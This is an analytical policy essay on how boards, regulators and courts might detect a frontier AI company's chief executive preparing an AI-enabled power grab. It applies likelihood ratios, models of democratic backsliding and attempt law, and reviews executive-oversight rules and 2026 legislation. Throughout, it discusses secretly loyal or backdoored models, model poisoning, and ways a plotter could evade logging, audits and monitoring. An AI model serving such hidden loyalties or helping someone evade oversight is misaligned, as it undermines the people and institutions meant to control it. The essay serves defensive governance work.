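The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. Suppose that 80% of honest frontier companies would sign a huge compute deal in a given year, and that 96% of plotters would. The ratio is 1.2, so news of the deal would raise a watcher's estimate of the chance that the company is plotting from 1% to about 1.2%. Even if every plotter signed such a deal, the ratio would be only 1.25. Watchers learn less from seeing a step when it is more common among honest companies.

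Suppose a company buys compute, wins a military contract, restricts a model and tightens security, and each step has a ratio of 1.2. Together the four steps multiply the odds of a plot by about 2.07, which raises its probability to about 2%. An observer would need 26 such steps before a plot looked more likely than not.

A single unusual act can be much stronger evidence. Suppose the chief executive also exempts himself from the company's logging of AI use without explanation, and that half of plotters but only 5% of honest leaders would do this. Because plotters are ten times as likely to do it, the probability that he is plotting rises from 2% to about 17%.

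All these inputs are assumptions, and the answer depends heavily on them. If the initial suspicion were one in 10,000, the same five observations would raise it only to 0.2%. If a quarter of honest leaders skipped logging out of habit or impatience, the exemption would raise the suspicion from 2% to 4% instead of 17%.

The multiplication also assumes that the steps are independent, meaning that one step doesn't make the others more likely, either among honest companies or among plotters. In real businesses, the steps are linked. A company that buys a lot of chips needs big customers to pay for them, and a better model attracts spies. If all four ordinary steps follow from the same growth, it may be right to count them only once, which lowers the final figure to about 11%. Assuming independence can also make the figure too low, because harmless-looking steps can fit together in a way that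 honest work seldom would.

Even at 17%, an accusation would probably be false. On these assumptions, about 21 of every 1,000 leaders who have taken all four ordinary steps are plotters. The logging exemption would pick out roughly ten of them, along with 49 honest people. That is a good reason to ask who approved the exemption and why, but not to dismiss anyone or accuse them publicly, which could ruin an innocent person and make colleagues less willing to listen next time.

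### Leaders who remove checks lawfully

Political scientists have the same difficulty with elected leaders who weaken courts, electoral rules or the press by legal means. In *Democracy and its Vulnerabilities*, Luo and Przeworski (2023) call this "backsliding" and define it as a process in which a government takes every opportunity to reduce citizens' ability to remove it democratically. They ask how a series of steps can end in catastrophe without the people it harms reacting in time.

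One answer is that citizens don't know what the leader wants. *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (Chiopris, Nalepa and Vanberg, 2025) models this uncertainty, and *Theories of Democratic Backsliding* (Grillo, Luo and colleagues, 2024) explains the model. In the model, the leader is either an "ideologue" or a "closet autocrat". Both want the same radical policy and need an institutional reform to carry it out. The ideologue would use the reform only for that policy, while the autocrat would also use it to gather power. Voters can see the reform but not the motive. They will support reforms up to a certain size, and that limit is lower when autocrats are more common and higher when voters want a lot of change.

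In one outcome of the model, both kinds of leader propose the largest reform that voters will accept. The likelihood ratio is one, so voters learn nothing from the proposal about which kind of leader they have. Voters who detest authoritarian rule can therefore keep an autocrat in office and regret it later. Chiopris and colleagues report that a survey experiment in Poland supported the model's implications.

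A plotting executive would have the same reason to imitate an honest but impatient one, and would ask for exactly as much freedom from oversight as the board would grant anyone. The board could set a stricter limit that a plotter would find hard to accept. But in the model, voters who insist on very modest reforms may also lose policies they want. Likewise, a company that never granted an exception would probably sometimes respond too slowly to a real emergency.

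Knowing what a leader is doing may not be enough either. Luo and Przeworski find that citizens may knowingly accept backsliding because they like the incumbent so much. A government delighted with a supplier's models might accept weak oversight for a similar reason. Luo and Przeworski also find that a leader may backslide because citizens would otherwise certainly remove him. Kastner's fictional chief executive is closer to this second case, since he acts when he expects to lose control.

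Boards might also learn from a model by Howell and colleagues, which Grillo and colleagues include in their review. In the model, a court or legislature may let a leader take extra powers because it might want him to have them in a future crisis. Refusing his next request leaves him with the powers he already has, so he can expand them again. A board that grants a temporary exemption from logging could end up in the same position unless the exemption expires automatically.

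Watchers can also have a motive to raise false alarms. In Miller's model, also covered in the review, an opposition that would gain office by raising the alarm is tempted to "cry wolf". If the public is very ready to mobilise, the opposition raises the alarm so often that the leader has less to lose by actually seizing power. An AI company's competitors would also profit from an accusation against it, so their warnings need checking. But the competitors may be right, and they may understand the technology better than anyone else outside the company.

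Suspicion also depends on loyalty. *Are Citizens Vigilant of Changing the Balance of Power* found in a Polish experiment that people judged plans to alter checks and balances as benign when their own party proposed them and malicious when another party did. They were also less wary of an administrative reform. An executive's admirers and enemies would probably suspect very different motives behind the same exemption.

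The comparison with politics is limited because employees and customers usually can't remove a chief executive the way voters can remove a president at an election. They can leave, which may put pressure on the company, but when employees leave, fewer people remain inside to notice preparation for a power grab.

### When does preparation become a crime?

Criminal courts have long had to decide how far someone can go towards a crime before the state may punish them. Lumen Learning's *8.1 Attempt*, a chapter of an American textbook, explains that neither planning an offence nor merely preparing for it counts as an attempt. It is hard to decide where preparation ends and an attempt begins.

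In 1927 New York's highest court overturned the conviction of Charles Rizzo for attempted robbery. Rizzo and three other men, two of them armed, had driven around looking for a clerk who was supposed to be carrying a payroll. They never found him, and the court decided that although their purpose was clear, they had not come close enough to the robbery to be guilty of attempting it.

The "unequivocality" test instead treats conduct as an attempt only if the conduct by itself shows that the person had no purpose except to commit the crime. No data centre or defence contract could meet that standard. A model trained to hide its loyalty to the chief executive might come closer, but it would not prove what he meant to use it for.

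The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute wrote as a template for state laws, requires a "substantial step" that strongly corroborates the person's criminal purpose. The treatise section *§ 27.09 Model Penal Code* explains that the drafters wanted to "broaden the scope of attempt liability" because someone who takes such a step on purpose is already dangerous. The Code's examples include searching for the intended victim, so Rizzo would probably have been convicted under it. They also include possessing materials that can serve no lawful purpose in the circumstances, which almost by definition excludes dual-use steps.

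According to *§ 27.06 Actus Reus of Criminal Attempts*, the more serious the threatened crime and the clearer the proof of intent, the earlier a preparatory step may count as an attempt. Few crimes are more serious than seizing a state, so a court might accept an early step as enough. But it would still need evidence of intent, such as a diary or a record of conversations with an AI system.

Prosecutors often charge plotters with conspiracy instead, because the crime can be complete once people agree on a plan and, under many statutes, one of them acts on it. Seditious conspiracy, the American offence of plotting to overthrow the government by force, requires at least two people, so an executive who plotted only with AI systems would probably not be guilty of it. Prosecutors might have a stronger case for an ordinary charge such as fraud if the company had sold the government a model with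 a hidden loyalty.

The law is rightly cautious here because a prison sentence requires near certainty, but a board can withdraw an exemption from logging on a 2% suspicion, or with no suspicion at all.

### What would an honest executive do differently?

A question helps to separate honest leaders from plotters only if the two would tend to answer it differently. Oversight is the natural thing to ask about, because accepting it would take some of an honest executive's time and privacy but could ruin a plotter's plans.

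A watcher can therefore ask whether a new control applies to the leader who introduced it. If the threat of spies justifies logging every engineer's use of a model, it also justifies logging the chief executive's use, since spies could steal his password too. An honest leader may still object because his messages include legal advice and personnel matters, but the company can keep the logs and restrict who reads them.

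Watchers can also check whether a measure goes further than its stated purpose requires. Kastner's chief executive says he is investigating spies, which would require reading access records but not the power to change how the next model is trained. The employees who gave him access could have noticed the mismatch by asking what each permission was for, even if they didn't suspect a coup.

The most revealing sign may be whether the leader turned down an option that would have served the stated purpose equally well with more oversight. In the story, an outside security firm could have run the inquiry and reported to the board. If a leader rejects such an option, the reason he gives at the time is worth recording. It may be a good one, because outsiders can be slow, expensive or indiscreet. Someone other than the leader should judge whether the option would have worked equally well.

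Good answers provide little reassurance. With the numbers used earlier, the estimated chance that a leader is plotting falls only from 2% to about 1.1% when he accepts logging, because half of plotters would accept it too. Once the questions are well known, a careful plotter will prepare for them, and the answers will reveal even less. But to pass, he must accept logs, narrower access and an outside investigator, all of which make the plot harder. Demanding these conditions can therefore protect the company even when a leader's response reveals nothing about his motives.

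### Rules that need no proof of intent

A small firm can require two signatures on every large payment without accusing its bookkeeper of anything. American securities law similarly requires directors and senior officers of listed companies, generally within two business days, to report trades in their own company's shares, whether or not anybody suspects them of insider dealing.

**Logging and joint approval should cover executives.** These rules remove the excuse that an urgent or confidential project has to bypass the usual controls. A second person must approve any change to a model's training, and the request stays on record. Kastner's chief executive could not have plotted with an unlogged assistant if nobody at the company could run one. A leader might try to get around the rules by claiming an emergency or appointing compliant approvers, so exceptions should expire automatically and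 be reviewed by someone the leader can't dismiss. That reviewer also needs time to read them, which is hard to ensure when staff at AI companies review only a tiny share of what their agents do.

Such a rule would also make violations more informative. Suppose it cut the share of honest leaders with unexplained exemptions from 5% to 0.5%, while half of plotters still took them. An exemption would then raise the estimated probability that a leader is plotting from 2% to about 68%. If the rule deterred more plotters, so that only 10% took an exemption, that probability would rise to about 30% instead, but the other 90% of plotters would have to work under a logging rule they wanted to avoid.

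Forethought recommends that AI developers **disclose how they use compute**. An executive could then no longer explain a large block of busy chips just by mentioning a secret product. Companies would object, often correctly, that rivals could work out their research plans. To prevent that, they could report to a regulator in confidence, and cloud suppliers could confirm the totals. But an executive could push for categories so broad that they reveal nothing, and a small project could go unnoticed within an accurate category such as "research". Disclosure would work better against someone running a huge private AI workforce than against someone making a modest change to one model.

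**Outside audits.** If outsiders audit a model, insiders can no longer deflect scrutiny by saying they have tested it themselves. Banerjee and Aarne recommend examining a model's behaviour, its internal workings and records of what went into its training. They consider all these methods significantly underdeveloped, so a clean result today is weak evidence. They also propose that the government organise exercises in which intelligence agencies test AI companies' security and specialist firms try to poison frontier models. Auditors who caught most of the flaws planted in these exercises would deserve more trust than auditors who had never been tested this way.

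An executive who can't prevent an audit might try to narrow its scope or choose a lenient auditor. Financial regulation offers a partial remedy. Since 2002, American law has put a committee of independent directors in charge of hiring a listed company's financial auditor, and has forbidden executives to mislead that auditor. Executives therefore don't formally choose who audits them, though independent directors have still missed many frauds since then.

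**If a government already uses several companies' AI models**, no supplier can easily claim that the state must accept its terms because nothing else is good enough. Forethought adds that no single person should be able to direct enough military AI systems to stage a coup. Without this second rule, a general or president could command all the suppliers' models at once. A leader could object that one integrated system is cheaper, or that only a merged national project can keep up with China. Forethought advises against centralising AI development unless that is necessary to reduce other risks, and wants safeguards against coups built into any centralised project.

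Each of these rules gives power to whoever enforces it. An official who can read every executive's logs or block every model could abuse that power, and Forethought counts heads of state among the people most likely to stage an AI-enabled coup. The rules should therefore not restrain chief executives by making a president unaccountable. Sharing enforcement among directors, regulators, legislators and independent evaluators is slower, but a plotter would then have to get past more than one of them.

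Such rules should be easier to agree on before anyone knows who will be ahead. Forethought argues that even very powerful leaders would want strong protections if they didn't know whether they or somebody else would end up in control. It also expects safeguards to last longer if they are efficient and people understand the reasons for them. Both points are plausible, but the first becomes weaker as one company pulls ahead and its leader has less reason to worry about losing.

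### Do the rules of December 2026 reach executives?

The newest American commitments are voluntary. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, and that it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the administration's task force met the signatories.

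Each company agreed to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, when the companies also "aim" to have had an independent board committee review their compliance. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

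These controls apply to models' behavior. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the aim of ensuring that "models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". A secretly loyal model might do that, and the new controls might catch it. But if a chief executive uses a model through his own account, with permissions he has granted himself, the model's access is not unexpected. The board committee is the most promising part for detecting such use because independent directors could ask about executives' access, though the published milestones don't require them to.

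Congress has three serious proposals before it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Who would test models | What it would add |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
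| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | A licence before a model's release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding standards, and tests before internal as well as external use |

The draft SAFE AI Act would come closest to restraining an insider. It would bring in government testers, whom a chief executive couldn't dismiss, before employees began to use a model. A rule that applies only to release does little about a model that stays inside the company. The draft would also let a federal testing centre require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight" over AI development, which could stop a leader from handing all research to AI systems. However, Hashim and colleagues warn that most of its measures would take 18 months to take effect. They describe tests of models and duties on companies, but mention no requirement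 to log executives' own use or to make them seek a second approval, though a regulator might add such requirements later.

European law has a similar gap. The European Union's AI Act regulates general-purpose models mainly after a company puts them on the market. Under its preamble, the duties on developers should not apply to a model used purely for internal processes, if those processes aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A company that kept its best model for its own research might therefore have to tell the EU little about it. The EU's whistleblower rules protect people who report breaches of the Act, but an executive's private use of an internal model may not breach it.

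California goes further than the accord or the European rules in one respect. Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased model weights from unauthorised changes by people inside the company as well as outside it. This covers insiders in principle, but the company decides which changes are authorised, and the chief executive may be the person who authorises them. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) expect the way California implements the law to affect AI regulation across the United States and abroad, so a strict interpretation of this duty could have effects well beyond the state.

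The same law makes large developers provide an anonymous internal channel for safety concerns. Officers and directors receive regular reports from it, but not reports of employees' accusations against them. This is a sensible check on executives, but the special protections apply only to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who was eligible. An accountant who spotted an unexplained computing bill, or an IT worker who happened to open an incriminating email, would probably not qualify.

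Such people would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects any employee who reports what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law. It would help someone who found a secretly loyal model on its way to a government customer, but it would help much less with an earlier warning. Most groundwork is legal, so an employee who reports a worrying but lawful exemption may have no violation to cite.
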